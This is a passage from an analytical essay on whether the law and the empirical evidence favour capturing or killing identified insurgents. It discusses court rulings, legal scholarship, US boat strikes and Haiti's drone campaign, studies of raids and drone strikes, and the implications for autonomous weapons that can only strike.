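Israel's Supreme Court had already gone somewhat further. The Public Committee Against Torture in Israel, a human rights group, had challenged the army's policy of killing Palestinian militants. In December 2006 the court neither approved nor banned the whole policy but set conditions for each attack. One condition was that the army may not attack a civilian who is taking a direct part in hostilities "if a less harmful means can be employed".

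The court recognised that arrest is sometimes impossible, and that it can involve "a risk so great to the lives of the soldiers" that the law does not require it. An arrest may also endanger bystanders more than holding back would. The judges thought arrest would be most practical in occupied territory, where the army controls the area.

On a close reading, this is stricter than section IX. If only a very great risk excuses soldiers from attempting an arrest, they must accept smaller risks, whereas Melzer would require them to accept almost no additional risk. The judgment has limited authority for other countries because the court classified the militants as civilians, not as members of an armed force, and relied partly on the principle of proportionality in Israeli domestic law. Goodman (2013) nevertheless presented the ruling in *What Obama won't say about drones* as a better reading of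 modern international law than the White House's.

### The man in the shower

Ryan Goodman, a law professor at New York University, has made the most detailed case that a limited duty to capture already exists. *The Power to Kill or Capture Enemy Combatants* (Goodman 2013) opens with invented scenes. In one, special forces find the commander they are looking for in the shower, with his back to them and unaware that they are there. They could easily seize him, but they shoot him in the head. In another, a platoon finds a fighter with a handgun at the bottom of a well, with no food and no rope. The platoon is in no hurry, but it drops three grenades on him. In a third, a government could capture a man more easily than kill him, but decides to kill him because holding him prisoner would cause diplomatic trouble.

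Goodman's legal argument relies on the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. Article 35 prohibits weapons and methods of war that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Article 41 protects anyone who is hors de combat, including people in the power of the enemy. Critics had dismissed the duty to capture as the private opinion of Jean Pictet, a former vice-president of the ICRC, and said that governments had rejected it in the 1970s. Goodman went back to the records and concluded that the states that negotiated the treaty had agreed to prohibit manifestly unnecessary killing, even of combatants.

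He attached narrow conditions to the rule. In a later exchange on Lawfare, a website about national security law, he wrote that it applies, for example, when capture would be equally effective and would not put the attacker's forces at risk. Soldiers who broke the rule would not necessarily commit a crime.

#### The replies

Kevin Jon Heller, a scholar of international law, disputed Goodman's historical evidence in *A Response to Goodman About the (Supposed) Duty to Capture* (Opinio Juris, 2013). Goodman had relied on a passage by the jurist Henri Meyrowitz. Heller pointed out that Meyrowitz was writing about weapons that not only disable a soldier but also make his death from his wounds after the battle inevitable. A ban on such weapons does not settle whether a soldier with an ordinary rifle may fire it.

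Jens David Ohlin, another American law professor, thinks that the two sides use the word "necessity" for different ideas. In human rights law, a measure is necessary only if nothing milder would do. In the law of war, military necessity covers whatever helps to defeat the enemy and is not otherwise forbidden, an idea that goes back to the American army's Lieber Code of 1863. Ohlin argues that anyone who reads the human rights meaning into the law of war is bringing human rights law into war without admitting it. He also argues that specific prohibitions, such as those on poison and on killing prisoners, do not together amount to a general ban on unnecessary killing.

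Schmitt rejects the duty to capture but would treat a fighter as hors de combat once soldiers have effectively captured him, even if he has not surrendered. He expects this approach to produce the same result as Goodman's in many cases. It would plausibly protect the man in the shower, as well as a disarmed, surrounded fighter who shouts that he will never surrender. Goodman argued similarly, in his reply to Ohlin on Lawfare, that a defenceless fighter may already be in the enemy's power.

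Under current law, the critics seem to have the stronger argument against a general duty to capture. Article 35's wording fits the choice of a weapon better than the choice between shooting and arresting, and applying it to insurgencies requires further argument because the treaty mainly governs wars between states. Goodman has a stronger case when the fighter is helpless, and even Schmitt largely agrees with the outcome there. They still disagree about insurgents whom a force has found but not yet cornered, like the commander visiting his relatives or the man with the rifle on the village road, and a kill-on-sight rule is mostly meant for such people.

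### Capture as American policy

Corn, Blank and colleagues argue in *Capture Instead of Kill* that Goodman confuses law with policy. The United States has at times preferred capture without accepting a legal duty to attempt it. In 2013, President Obama adopted such a policy, which required that capture be infeasible before killing a target, mainly because interrogators can learn from prisoners. Schmitt also writes that forces usually prefer capture for operational and policy reasons.

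How difficult and dangerous it is to capture someone depends on the place. On 5 October 2013, American commandos seized Abu Anas al-Libi outside his home in Tripoli. US prosecutors had charged him over the 1998 embassy bombings in East Africa. On the same day, a team of Navy SEALs landed at Barawe in Somalia to capture an al-Shabaab commander, came under heavy fire and withdrew without him.

A government can also find capture infeasible for reasons other than danger to its soldiers. Goodman cites an account of the Obama years in which officials acknowledged that they had an incentive to kill suspects because detaining them was difficult. The administration had closed the CIA's secret prisons and wanted to close Guantánamo, and one official said of suspects, "There is nowhere to put them." Under Goodman's rule, such reasons could not justify a killing, but when officials interpret a policy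 in private, outsiders can hardly find out whether they used those reasons to justify one.

### When police rules apply

The argument so far assumes an armed conflict. Fighting between a state and an armed group counts as one only if the group is organised and the fighting is well beyond the level of riots and ordinary crime. Outside armed conflict, law-enforcement rules apply, and the police may kill someone only when strictly necessary to protect life, even if that person belongs to a violent group.

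Law-enforcement rules also apply to some people within a war. The ICRC holds that when a civilian fights only occasionally, a force that wants to stop him between his hostile acts must follow the standards of law enforcement or self-defence. On this view, soldiers may arrest a farmer on Tuesday for firing at a patrol on Monday, but they may not attack him for it.

The leading case on such killings is *McCann v United Kingdom*. In March 1988, British special forces shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. The soldiers had been told that the three had a car bomb and could set it off by pressing a button. But the three were unarmed and carried no detonator, and their car in Gibraltar contained no bomb, although police later found explosives they had left in Spain.

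The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1995, by ten votes to nine, that the United Kingdom had violated the suspects' right to life. It accepted that the soldiers honestly believed they had to shoot to prevent an explosion, but it faulted the planning of the operation. The authorities had let the suspects enter Gibraltar when they could have stopped them at the border, and had presented guesses about the bomb to the soldiers as certainties. These decisions, made by people who were not in danger, were part of the reason an arrest looked too dangerous by the time the soldiers met the suspects.

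The court applied similar reasoning to much heavier fighting in Chechnya. In February 2000, insurgents retreating from the capital, Grozny, entered the village of Katyr-Yurt, and Russian aircraft dropped bombs on it that could cause damage more than a kilometre away. The bombing killed Zara Isayeva's son and three nieces as the family tried to leave. In *Isayeva v Russia* (2005), the court accepted that Russia could deploy the army, even with aircraft and artillery. But Russia had declared neither martial law nor a state of emergency, and the court held that using such bombs in a populated area was incompatible with the caution expected of a law-enforcement body.

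*Isayeva* shows that a government fighting insurgents on its own territory may have to answer to human rights judges for how it planned an operation. The case concerned the bombing of a village, so it doesn't settle whether the Russians could have shot one identified insurgent without trying to arrest him. Other states answer to no comparable court, and the United States denies that its human rights treaty obligations apply to what its forces do abroad.

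### The boats

Since 2 September 2025, the American military has attacked boats that it accuses of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. By 1 December 2026, it had destroyed at least 81 vessels and killed at least 249 people (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026, *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*). That is about three deaths per boat. The strikes paused for about two months in the summer and then resumed (ABC7, 2026, *US strikes vessel in eastern Pacific, killing 2 people in first attack*). A strike on 30 November killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*).

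The people on the boats are alleged smugglers, not insurgents, but the strikes are a test case for killing people on sight when a government could arrest them. Although arrests at sea are dangerous, the US Coast Guard has for years routinely stopped drug boats by firing warning shots, using marksmen in helicopters to shoot out the engines, and sending a crew to board.

The Trump administration told Congress in October 2025 that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. If there is no armed conflict, Schmitt and Parks's defence of kill-on-sight does not apply, and the crews may be killed only to protect life. Schmitt himself argued soon after the first strike that there was no such conflict. *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful* (Chamberlin, Lusk and McNamara, 2026) also describes the campaign as an unlawful expansion of military force into law enforcement.

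Even in an armed conflict, carrying drugs would probably not make someone a lawful target under the ICRC's guidance. Melzer classes smuggling weapons and financing fighters as general preparation, for which a civilian does not normally lose protection. Smuggling cocaine that might later pay for weapons is further removed from any fighting. Governments that read the law more broadly might dispute this, but they would still have to identify a battle the crews were taking part in.

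In the first attack, a second strike reportedly killed people who had survived the initial strike and were clinging to the wreck. Legal experts quoted in PBS News' *What the law says about killing survivors of a boat strike* (2025) said that attacking the survivors would have been a crime. The two sides of the kill-or-capture dispute agree on this point, because shipwrecked people are hors de combat (out of the fight) and a rule that allows killing on sight would not have allowed killing them even in a real war.

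After a strike in October 2025, the United States rescued two survivors and sent them home to Colombia and Ecuador. Ecuador released its citizen because it had no evidence that he had committed a crime there. The United States had tried to kill both men but did not prosecute them once it had them in custody. This suggests that the evidence behind a strike can be too weak, or too secret, for a prosecution, though it doesn't prove that the men were innocent.

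The administration's full legal reasoning is in a Justice Department memo that remains secret. On 30 September 2026, a federal judge in New York found that the Pentagon had treated the memo as its working law and ordered the government to give it to him by 14 October so that he could decide whether to release it, according to *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026) by the ACLU, one of the groups that sued for the memo. Bert, a retired Coast Guard admiral, proposes in *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026) that Congress end the strikes through the annual defence bill.

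The War Powers Resolution of 1973 normally gives a president 60 days to end hostilities that Congress has not authorised. In the part of its reasoning that is public, the administration argued that the strikes were not "hostilities" because drones carried out most of them and the crews of the boats were too far away to endanger Americans. Techdirt's *Trump OLC On Boat Strikes* (2025) mocked this as the claim that killing people becomes more justified the less of a threat they pose. The argument may be a defensible reading of the law, but it makes the safety of one's own side a reason for less oversight.

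### Haiti

In Haiti, the argument for killing is stronger and arrest is far more dangerous. Armed gangs control large areas, have killed thousands of people and have driven more than a million from their homes. In 2025 the government created a task force that attacks them with small explosive drones. A remote pilot wearing video goggles steers each drone into its target. The task force includes foreign contractors from Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince, and operates outside the normal oversight of the police, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*.

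JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* reports that Human Rights Watch counted 141 strikes and at least 1,243 deaths between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, or almost nine deaths per strike. According to AP, the dead included 17 children and 43 adults not believed to belong to any criminal group, together about 5% of the total. The true share may be much higher, because relatives and gang members told reporters for Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026) that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians.

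Human Rights Watch applies law-enforcement rules and calls many of the drone strikes in Haiti extrajudicial killings. It says videos of the attacks suggest attempts to kill particular people rather than a police response to an immediate danger. Peoples Dispatch's *Over 1200 killed in drone strikes in Haiti* (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called the use of force unnecessary and probably unlawful.

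A lawyer for the government could reply that gangs which hold territory and fight in organised units are parties to an armed conflict. That is at least arguable for the gangs, though hardly for the boats. If the lawyer is right, kill-on-sight would allow attacks on the gangs' fighters. The ICRC's and the Israeli court's tests would often allow them too, because police would have to fight their way into a crowded district to arrest anyone. Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians* (2026) noted in March that the security forces had yet to capture a major gang leader.

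But danger to the police can't justify every strike. The deadliest killed 57 people. Under law-enforcement rules, someone would have had to judge that each of those deaths was necessary to protect life, which is very hard to believe. Under the law of war, the attackers would still have needed grounds to think that the people they targeted were fighters and that the expected harm to others was not excessive. The UN's office in Haiti said in early 2026 that it had seen no sign of investigations into the deaths.

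The campaign was continuing more slowly at the start of December 2026 because gangs had left some of the central districts where most of the strikes took place. Il Post reports that Salvadoran soldiers, who arrived in late October, now also use explosive drones, while the UN-backed Gang Suppression Force flies drones only for reconnaissance. A clergyman in the country told the paper that drones had helped the police take a strategic mountain post near Kenscoff, in an area where gangs had killed 164 civilians in July and August. He agreed, with some resignation, that the drones also did good. Opponents of the strikes have to take those 164 deaths into account, because people also die when forces wait until an arrest is possible.

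### Is it still war if only one side can die?

Paul Kahn, a legal philosopher at Yale, argued in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* (2002) that a side that faces no danger loses the ordinary moral permission to kill enemy soldiers. He was writing after NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone in combat.

1. Most soldiers have done nothing to deserve death. Many are conscripts, or believe what their government told them.
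2. They may nevertheless kill each other, because each is defending himself against people who are trying to kill him.
3. If one side can kill without any risk, its members can't appeal to self-defence against soldiers who have no means of harming them.
4. They need a different justification, which Kahn finds in policing. Police may use force against people who are guilty or threatening, and they have to meet stricter standards, including for the safety of bystanders.

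One objection to Kahn's argument is that armies have always tried to fight from safety. A gunner 20 kilometres behind the front is in little danger from the infantry he shells, and few people think he should stop. Kahn can answer that the gunner's side as a whole is still at risk. At Uruzgan, the Predator's crew were safe themselves but were protecting soldiers who were in danger.

If the moral permission to kill depends on whether anyone on the force's side is in danger, a government with a force of machines could regain it by sending a platoon to stand near them. A better test would be what each killing is meant to prevent. If a machine shoots a man who is about to fire on villagers, the shooting defends them, and the police could do the same. Killing him while he walks home alone may prevent an attack next week, but it protects nobody at that moment, and police may not kill a suspect to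 prevent a later attack if they can arrest him.

The first step also fits insurgents less well than conscripts, because someone who volunteers to bomb markets is not innocent in the way a drafted teenager is. But many insurgents are forced to join, and a weapon can't establish a person's guilt from the air. Courts usually do that, and they need the defendant alive to hold a trial.

In *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers* (2010), Gabriella Blum, a law professor at Harvard, objects that the law counts the death of an enemy soldier as no loss, whether he is a commando or a cook. She proposes that the law consider the threat a soldier poses as well as his status, and that it require forces to capture or disable an enemy instead of killing him whenever that is feasible. The ICRC's guidance already makes a distinction based on threat among insurgents, since it protects a group's cook unless he also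 fights. It makes no such distinction for a state's army, and people who want equal rules for both sides object to this.

The earlier formula for when to fire embodies the assumption that Blum rejects. It weighs a civilian's death (*C*), danger to one's own side (*S*) and an insurgent's escape (*M*), but not the insurgent's own life. If his life has weight *E*, firing looks better than holding fire when

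*p* > *C* / (*C* + *S* + *M* − *E*)

provided that *S* + *M* is greater than *E*. Otherwise firing is never better. Suppose, as before, that *C* = 1 and *M* = 0.25, and that an insurgent's life counts for a tenth of a civilian's. A soldier with *S* = 1 should then be 47% sure instead of 44%, which hardly matters. A machine with *S* = 0 should be 87% sure instead of 80%. If the insurgent's life counts for a quarter of a civilian's, the soldier's threshold is still only 50%, but the machine should not kill him merely to prevent his escape, even if it is certain who he is.

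The weights are again invented, and *M* could be large enough to outweigh the life of a bomb-maker who is likely to kill several people. But the calculation shows why Blum's argument has more force against machines than against soldiers: a modest concern for the enemy, which changes very little when a soldier's life is at stake, can decide the matter when no soldier is at risk.

### When no captor is in danger

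When officials call an arrest infeasible, they often mean it is too dangerous for the people who would carry it out. A US Justice Department paper made public in 2013 listed undue risk to American personnel among the factors that could make capture infeasible. The table shows how much each position depends on that danger.

| Position | When a force may not kill an identified insurgent | If no captor is at risk |
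|---|---|---|
| Schmitt and Parks | When he is hors de combat, which for Schmitt includes being effectively captured | Almost nothing changes |
| ICRC guidance | When killing is manifestly unnecessary, with hardly any duty to accept extra risk | Capture is required more often, unless it endangers civilians |
| Israeli Supreme Court | When a less harmful means is available, even at some risk to soldiers | Capture is required more often, unless it endangers civilians |
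| Goodman | When capture is equally effective and does not endanger the attackers | Only effectiveness remains to be shown |
| Law-enforcement rules | Unless killing is strictly necessary to protect life | The force can't plead self-defence, but may still defend others |

Schmitt's concession could matter more with machines than he presumably intended. Suppose several armed drones surround an insurgent in an open field, and he can't harm them or escape. One could argue that they have effectively captured him. Schmitt might reply that a man isn't captured until someone can take him into custody, which the drones can't do. In that case, whether the insurgent is a lawful target may depend on whether the machines could complete the arrest.

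Bystanders remain at risk under every position, and using machines does not automatically remove that risk. A robot's attempt to arrest an insurgent in a crowded market could lead to a gunfight that kills more people than a single shot from the air. Melzer and the Israeli judges would both allow a force to decide against an arrest for that reason. Waiting for the insurgent to leave the market would often avoid the problem.

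A government could also avoid the duty by its choice of equipment. If it sends only drones that carry explosives, nobody there can make an arrest, and the operators can truthfully report that capture was infeasible. The well-documented reluctance to hold prisoners during the Obama years suggests that some governments would find this convenient. *McCann* offers the best answer, because the court considered what the authorities could have done earlier as well as the soldiers' decision to open fire. A court applying the same approach to autonomous weapons would ask why the force sent machines that could only kill, and whether it could have sent machines or people able to capture the man alive.

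## Do arrests weaken an insurgency more than killings do?

Even where the law lets a force kill an insurgent it could arrest, killing him may be a poor way to win the war. A kill-on-sight rule could save civilians in the long run, including those the insurgents would have killed, if killings end the insurgency sooner. But if killings mostly bring in new fighters, the war lasts longer and the government carries out more attacks. The most direct comparison comes from Israel, and it favours arrests. Most other studies cover only killings, and their results conflict.

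### What each does to an armed group

A dead insurgent can't go back to fighting, and his death frightens the others. Men who expect a missile stop using their phones and avoid meeting one another, which makes an ambush harder to plan. Kirchofer argues in *Targeted Killings and Compellence* that a campaign of killings can even compel leaders to call off attacks. But whatever the dead man knew is lost, his successor may be more violent, and his relatives may want revenge.

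Interrogators can question a captured insurgent. American special forces in Afghanistan organised their raids partly around gathering intelligence, according to *We Own the Night* (2012), a study of the raids. They located a man, killed or captured him, and used what they had seized or learned to choose the next target. Arrests also make fewer martyrs than killings do. But they require guards, prison space and eventually evidence that will persuade a judge. Guards may abuse prisoners, and prisoners may escape or rejoin the insurgency on release. In April 2011, more than 450 prisoners escaped from Kandahar's main prison through a tunnel the Taliban had dug.

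A little algebra shows what the choice depends on. Let *q* be the probability that the person is an insurgent, and let *k* and *a* be the average number of new fighters that a killing and an arrest attract. Let *h* be the share of his remaining time as a fighter that an arrested insurgent would spend in custody. Then

change in the number of insurgents per killing = *k* − *q*

change in the number of insurgents per arrest = *a* − *q* × *h*

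Arrest shrinks the insurgency more than killing does when *k* − *a* is greater than *q* × (1 − *h*). Suppose that *q* is 80%, and that the man would have fought for two more years but leaves prison after six months, so that *h* is 25%. A killing then removes 0.8 insurgents on average and an arrest removes 0.2, so arrest is better only if it attracts over 0.6 fewer recruits. If he stays in prison for the full two years, arrest is better even if it attracts only slightly fewer recruits. A state that can't hold prisoners for long therefore has a military reason to kill. The formula leaves out fear, which favours killing, and information, which favours arrest.

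### Killings and arrests in Israel

During the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, Israel killed some suspected militants and arrested many others. *What Happened to Suicide Bombings in Israel?* (Kaplan, Mintz and colleagues, 2005) analysed three years of suicide bombings, which increased until March 2002 and then fell steeply until the end of 2003.

They used a "terror-stock" model, which assumes that the rate of bombings depends on the "stock" of people available to plan and carry them out. Killings and arrests both reduce the stock, but they may also provoke recruitment that increases it. When the researchers fitted the model to the data, killings of suspected terrorists appeared to attract so many recruits that the rate of bombings rose. In the terms above, *k* was greater than *q*. Preventive arrests seemed to account for more of the later decline in bombings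 than killings did. Surprisingly, the deaths of Palestinian civilians were not associated with extra recruitment.

Three of the same researchers got a similar result in *Tactical Prevention of Suicide Bombings in Israel*, using shot-noise models, in which each event changes the rate of attacks by an amount that fades over time. Arrests appeared to lower the rate, and more bombings seemed to follow targeted killings. The study covers the same bombings from 2001 to 2003, so it checks the method but does not add a second piece of evidence.

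The model uses no direct data on people joining militant groups. It estimates recruitment from the bombings that followed a killing, but existing members may have carried out a planned attack early. Israel may also have killed more suspects when it expected more attacks, which would make killings look harmful even if they prevented some bombings.

The model's estimate for arrests may also include some of the effect of checkpoints, curfews and Israel's separation barrier, because these measures coincided with the arrests. Israeli troops reoccupied most of the large West Bank cities in the spring of 2002, just as the bombings peaked, and Israel began building the barrier soon afterwards. Soldiers could arrest large numbers of suspects because they controlled the streets. ICCT (2023), a counterterrorism research centre in The Hague, gives Israel's counterinsurgency and counterterrorism efforts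 as a whole as one explanation of the decline, without singling out arrests.

Other researchers studied the same uprising and reached different conclusions about killings. Jaeger and Paserman (2009), in *The Shape of Things to Come?*, found that killing Palestinian leaders reduced actual violence. The violence that militants intended rose when Israel killed a few leaders and fell when it killed more. According to Kirchofer, Hafez and Hatfield (2006) found no effect in *Do Targeted Assassinations Work?*. It is therefore still unclear whether killings raised, lowered or did not change the level of violence. The result for arrests is less contested, mostly because fewer people have tested it.

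Trying to arrest someone can also lead to more deaths than killing him would. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, defended Israel's killings by pointing out that hundreds of civilians died when the United States invaded Panama in 1989 to seize Manuel Noriega, and again when UN forces tried to capture members of a warlord's clan in Somalia in 1993. In both cases the forces had to fight their way to the suspects, unlike an army making an arrest in a city it already holds.

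The Israeli evidence is a reason not to replace soldiers with autonomous weapons that can only strike. Israel could carry out many of its killings from the air, as a strike drone would, but it needed soldiers on the ground to make arrests. A government without those soldiers could no longer make arrests, which have the better record, and would have to rely on killings, whose effect is disputed.

### Night raids in Afghanistan

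The largest body of evidence on raids to capture or kill suspected insurgents at home comes from Afghanistan. American special forces carried out 100 to 125 night raids a month in mid-2008. By 2010 and early 2011 they were carrying out about 600 a month, according to *We Own the Night*. *The Cost of Kill/Capture* (Open Society Foundations and The Liaison Office, 2011), the main study of the raids' consequences, draws on 77 interviews with Afghan elders, witnesses and victims, and on interviews with military officials. The officials said only a minority of raids were meant to kill.

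ISAF, the NATO-led coalition, said its troops fired no shots in 80% of the raids. The Christian Science Monitor's *Afghanistan* gives a later figure of 85%. ISAF never released the data behind these figures. If the figures are even roughly right, soldiers who broke into armed households in the dark could usually take a suspect without firing, even though they were in danger themselves.

#### How many civilians died

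Estimates of civilian deaths from night raids differ widely. Common Dreams (2011) reported that US special forces acknowledged only 38 civilian casualties from the raids, including both dead and wounded. The UN counted 98 civilians killed in search operations in 2009, most of them in night raids. It counted 18% fewer in 2010, or about 80, but warned that it may have missed some deaths because it couldn't reach many of the sites.

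IPS's *ISAF Data Show Night Raids Killed over 1,500 Afghan Civilians* (2011) infers a far higher number from ISAF's figures. It calculates that 6,282 raids in less than ten months killed about 2,844 people, and that soldiers fired in 20% of the raids, or 1,256. It assumes that each of these 1,256 raids killed its single target. That leaves 1,588 dead who were not targets, and the article treats most of them as civilians, typically relatives and neighbours who came out with guns to defend a home.

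This is too crude to rely on, because it would also count a commander's bodyguards as people who were not targets. But the official figures have the opposite fault. A military source told IPS that ISAF recorded every adult man killed in a raid as an insurgent. After a raid in Gardez in February 2010, ISAF announced the deaths of two insurgents who were in fact a district prosecutor and a local police chief.

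The UN's count implies one or two civilian deaths per 100 raids, and the IPS estimate implies about 25. Even 25 would be fewer than the 36 or more civilians killed per 100 American strikes outside declared war zones in 2010, although the raids and strikes had different targets in different places.

#### How many detainees were insurgents

The raids also detained many people who had done little or nothing. The US military detained about 5,500 people in Afghanistan in the first eleven months of 2010 and sent about 1,100 of them to its long-term prison at Parwan, according to Porter (2011), a journalist who obtained the prison's figures. It released the other 80% within two weeks. Porter concludes that they were innocent civilians. Open Society Foundations and The Liaison Office also think that many were not combatants, but note that some may have been insurgents against whom there was too little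 evidence.

One night in October 2010, American and Afghan troops gathered 80 to 100 men and boys in a village mosque in Kunduz province. A masked informant went along the rows giving a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Soldiers also looked for shoulders worn by a rifle strap, and for hands without calluses, which they took to mean that a man did not farm. They took 15 people to a base for questioning and eventually released all of them. An American officer who had helped to authorise raids told Open Society Foundations and The Liaison Office that when troops could not find the man they were after, they took someone who knew him.

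A kill-on-sight rule applied to the same 5,500 people would have killed about 4,400 whom the military released. No commander would have applied it that widely, since soldiers often detained all the men in a house just to question them. Still, much of the same intelligence led to both the arrests and the killings, and the people killed never got the review that detainees had after two weeks to establish who they were.

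#### Whether the raids worked

ISAF commanders called the raids their most successful tactic but offered no evidence. *We Own the Night* tentatively concludes that the raids did not weaken the Taliban, even though special forces killed or captured some 1,500 insurgent leaders in a year. A former adviser to General Petraeus told Open Society Foundations and The Liaison Office that the insurgents replaced their commanders faster than the Afghan government could replace its troops.

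The raids took place during a surge of troops and fighting, so we can't know how strong the Taliban would have been without them. But the formula suggests why so many arrests might have achieved so little. If only one detainee in five was an insurgent, each arrest removed at most 0.2 insurgents on average, and one angry new recruit for every five arrests would have cancelled the gain. The raids angered many Afghans. After one in Takhar province killed four people in May 2011, more than 2,000 protested for several days and tried to storm a military base. Detainees whom the Americans handed over to Afghan custody risked torture, and many had to pay bribes to get out.

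These results qualify the finding from Israel. Arrests seem to help when the force mostly arrests the right people and can hold them. In one district of Uruzgan, the Americans began asking a council of elders about suspects before each raid, and the elders reported better accuracy and fewer complaints.

Sending a robot into the house ahead of the soldiers might prevent some of the deaths. Troops shot people for running away, sleeping near a weapon or stepping outside, and in March 2010 they judged that an 81-year-old man had hostile intent because he picked up a mobile phone in bed. A robot could wait to see what a person was holding. But it would not correct a target list that named the wrong people, and a family woken at midnight by a robot may well be as angry as one woken by soldiers.

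### Four studies of the drones in Pakistan

The United States had no troops in Pakistan's tribal areas who could make arrests, so research there shows the effect of killing alone. This research is the closest evidence available for a campaign by autonomous weapons that can only strike. The main studies disagree, partly because each measures something different.

Johnston and Sarbahi (2016), in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, compared weeks with and without a strike in each of the seven tribal districts from 2007 to 2011. They argue that weather, the supply of drones and officials' work schedules made the exact week of a strike more or less random. Districts averaged 0.88 militant attacks a week overall, but 0.68 in weeks with a drone strike. After adjusting for differences between districts and between weeks, they estimate that a strike reduced attacks by about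 five percentage points and the number of people killed or injured by nearly 25. Attacks did not increase in neighbouring areas. The study does not show any effect beyond the week of the strike, so militants may have postponed some attacks.

Asfandyar Mir and Dylan Moore studied a longer period in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (2019), comparing places where American drones were allowed to fly with places where they were not. In the year before the programme, the area where drones would fly suffered about 21 insurgent attacks a month. Mir and Moore estimate that the programme prevented 9 to 13 attacks a month, and 51 to 86 casualties out of about 100. The damage done by the strikes was too small to explain this. Much of the effect came from insurgents' fear that a drone might be watching, which led them to move less, communicate less and distrust one another. Mir adds in CISAC's *The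 U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* that al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban also lost bases and had more and more desertions.

Anouk Rigterink's *The Wane of Command* (2020) finds that groups carried out more attacks worldwide after a drone strike killed their leader than after a strike aimed at their leader missed. Of about 379 strikes, 137 were aimed at an individual leader, according to Political Science Now's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism*. Rigterink treats the hits and misses as a natural experiment, because luck largely decided which strikes killed their target. The increase was statistically significant in three of the six months after a hit, when it ranged from 48 to 70%. She argues that new leaders have less control over their men, who often want more violence than their leaders do. Consistent with this, attacks on civilians and unclaimed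 attacks rose most.

Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, reach the bleakest result. They estimate that drone strikes caused 16% of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan from 2006 to 2016, and 2,964 deaths. They worried that earlier studies had confused cause and effect, because the United States might strike when it expects an attack, or when militants are on the move and therefore easy to hit but unlikely to attack. To avoid this problem, they compared gusty days with calm ones, since drones fly less on gusty days and gusts have no obvious connection with terrorism later in the week. They also found more anti-American protests and more internet searches for terms such as "jihad" after strikes.

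The size of this estimate is hard to believe. The paper also reports that one strike caused more than four attacks a day for a week. Over 420 strikes, that would be almost 12,000 attacks. For those to be 16% of the total, Pakistan would have to have suffered more than 70,000 attacks, or about 18 a day for eleven years. The direction of the effect may still be right.

Some of the results are compatible. Rigterink compared strikes that killed a leader with strikes that missed one, so she didn't measure the effect of the whole programme. Fear of drones may have suppressed violence in the tribal areas, as Mir and Moore found, while the deaths of leaders made their groups more violent elsewhere. In that case, surveillance did more to reduce violence than killing leaders did. Johnston and Sarbahi counted attacks only in and near the tribal areas, whereas Mahmood and Jetter counted them across Pakistan.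 Their result is harder to reconcile with the others, unless most of the extra attacks happened in distant cities.

People who live under the drones also disagree that strikes turn everyone against America. The political scientist Aqil Shah wrote in The Quint that most people he interviewed from the tribal areas supported the strikes, although almost a quarter described psychological harm from constant surveillance.

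The finding about fear is probably the most useful of these for a government choosing between armed and unarmed machines. Insurgents in Pakistan hid because drones killed people. Unarmed drones might cause some of the same fear if soldiers or police could act on the footage, but insurgents would presumably hide less if nobody did.

### How civilian deaths feed the insurgency

An attack that kills civilians can lead to more attacks by insurgents, who then kill other civilians. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter, Iyengar and colleagues, 2010) matched Afghan districts with similar past trends in violence and compared those where ISAF had just harmed civilians with those where it had not. A typical incident led to six additional violent incidents in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. The effect built up slowly, which fits recruitment and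 revenge better than a sudden loss of tips to the coalition. There was no sign that a mistaken air strike in one place raised violence in another.

They found no such reaction in Iraq. Condra and Shapiro studied Iraq again with more detailed data in *Who Takes the Blame?* (2012) and did find one. Insurgent attacks increased after coalition forces killed civilians and decreased after insurgents killed civilians. However, attacks did not increase after coalition killings in areas with a mixed population, and they did not decrease after insurgent killings in Sunni areas, where the insurgency had most support.

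Civilians do not always blame the two sides equally for harm. Lyall, Blair and Imai surveyed people in 204 villages in the Pashtun provinces where the Taliban were strongest for *Explaining Support for Combatants during Wartime* (2013). Asking directly about support for the Taliban would have been dangerous, so interviewers asked about policies, such as prison reform, and told some respondents that the Taliban or ISAF endorsed them. The difference in approval measured support for each side. People whom ISAF had harmed supported ISAF less and the Taliban more, but people whom the Taliban had harmed did not support ISAF any more.

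Lyall also produced the most troubling evidence on the other side. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), he studied Russian artillery fire in Chechnya from 2000 to 2005. Much of it was close to random, so he could compare shelled villages with similar villages that were not shelled. Insurgent attacks fell by 24% in the shelled villages relative to the others. Villages with more deaths or destruction did not have more attacks afterwards.

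Cruelty can therefore reduce attacks, at least for a while and in some places. *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, a study of Israel's practice of demolishing the homes of suicide bombers' families, likewise found fewer suicide attacks in the month after demolitions. Neither study justifies shelling villages, which is a war crime when it is indiscriminate, and neither compares the violence with arrests. But because harming civilians does not always backfire, a government that wants its machines to spare them needs a reason beyond military advantage.

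Recruitment may not rise in proportion to harm. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (Aghaieebeiklavasani and Rokni Lamouki, 2025) uses a mathematical model of a war between a government and insurgents to explore several possible relationships between the two. In one, recruitment barely rises when there is little harm, climbs sharply as harm increases, and then levels off. In another, recruitment falls again once the violence becomes severe, because people are too frightened or too poor to help. With some of these curves, a government that increases its firepower can lose a war it would otherwise have won. Afghanistan could lie on the rising part of such a curve and Chechnya on the falling part, but the model is theoretical and nobody has measured where either country lies.

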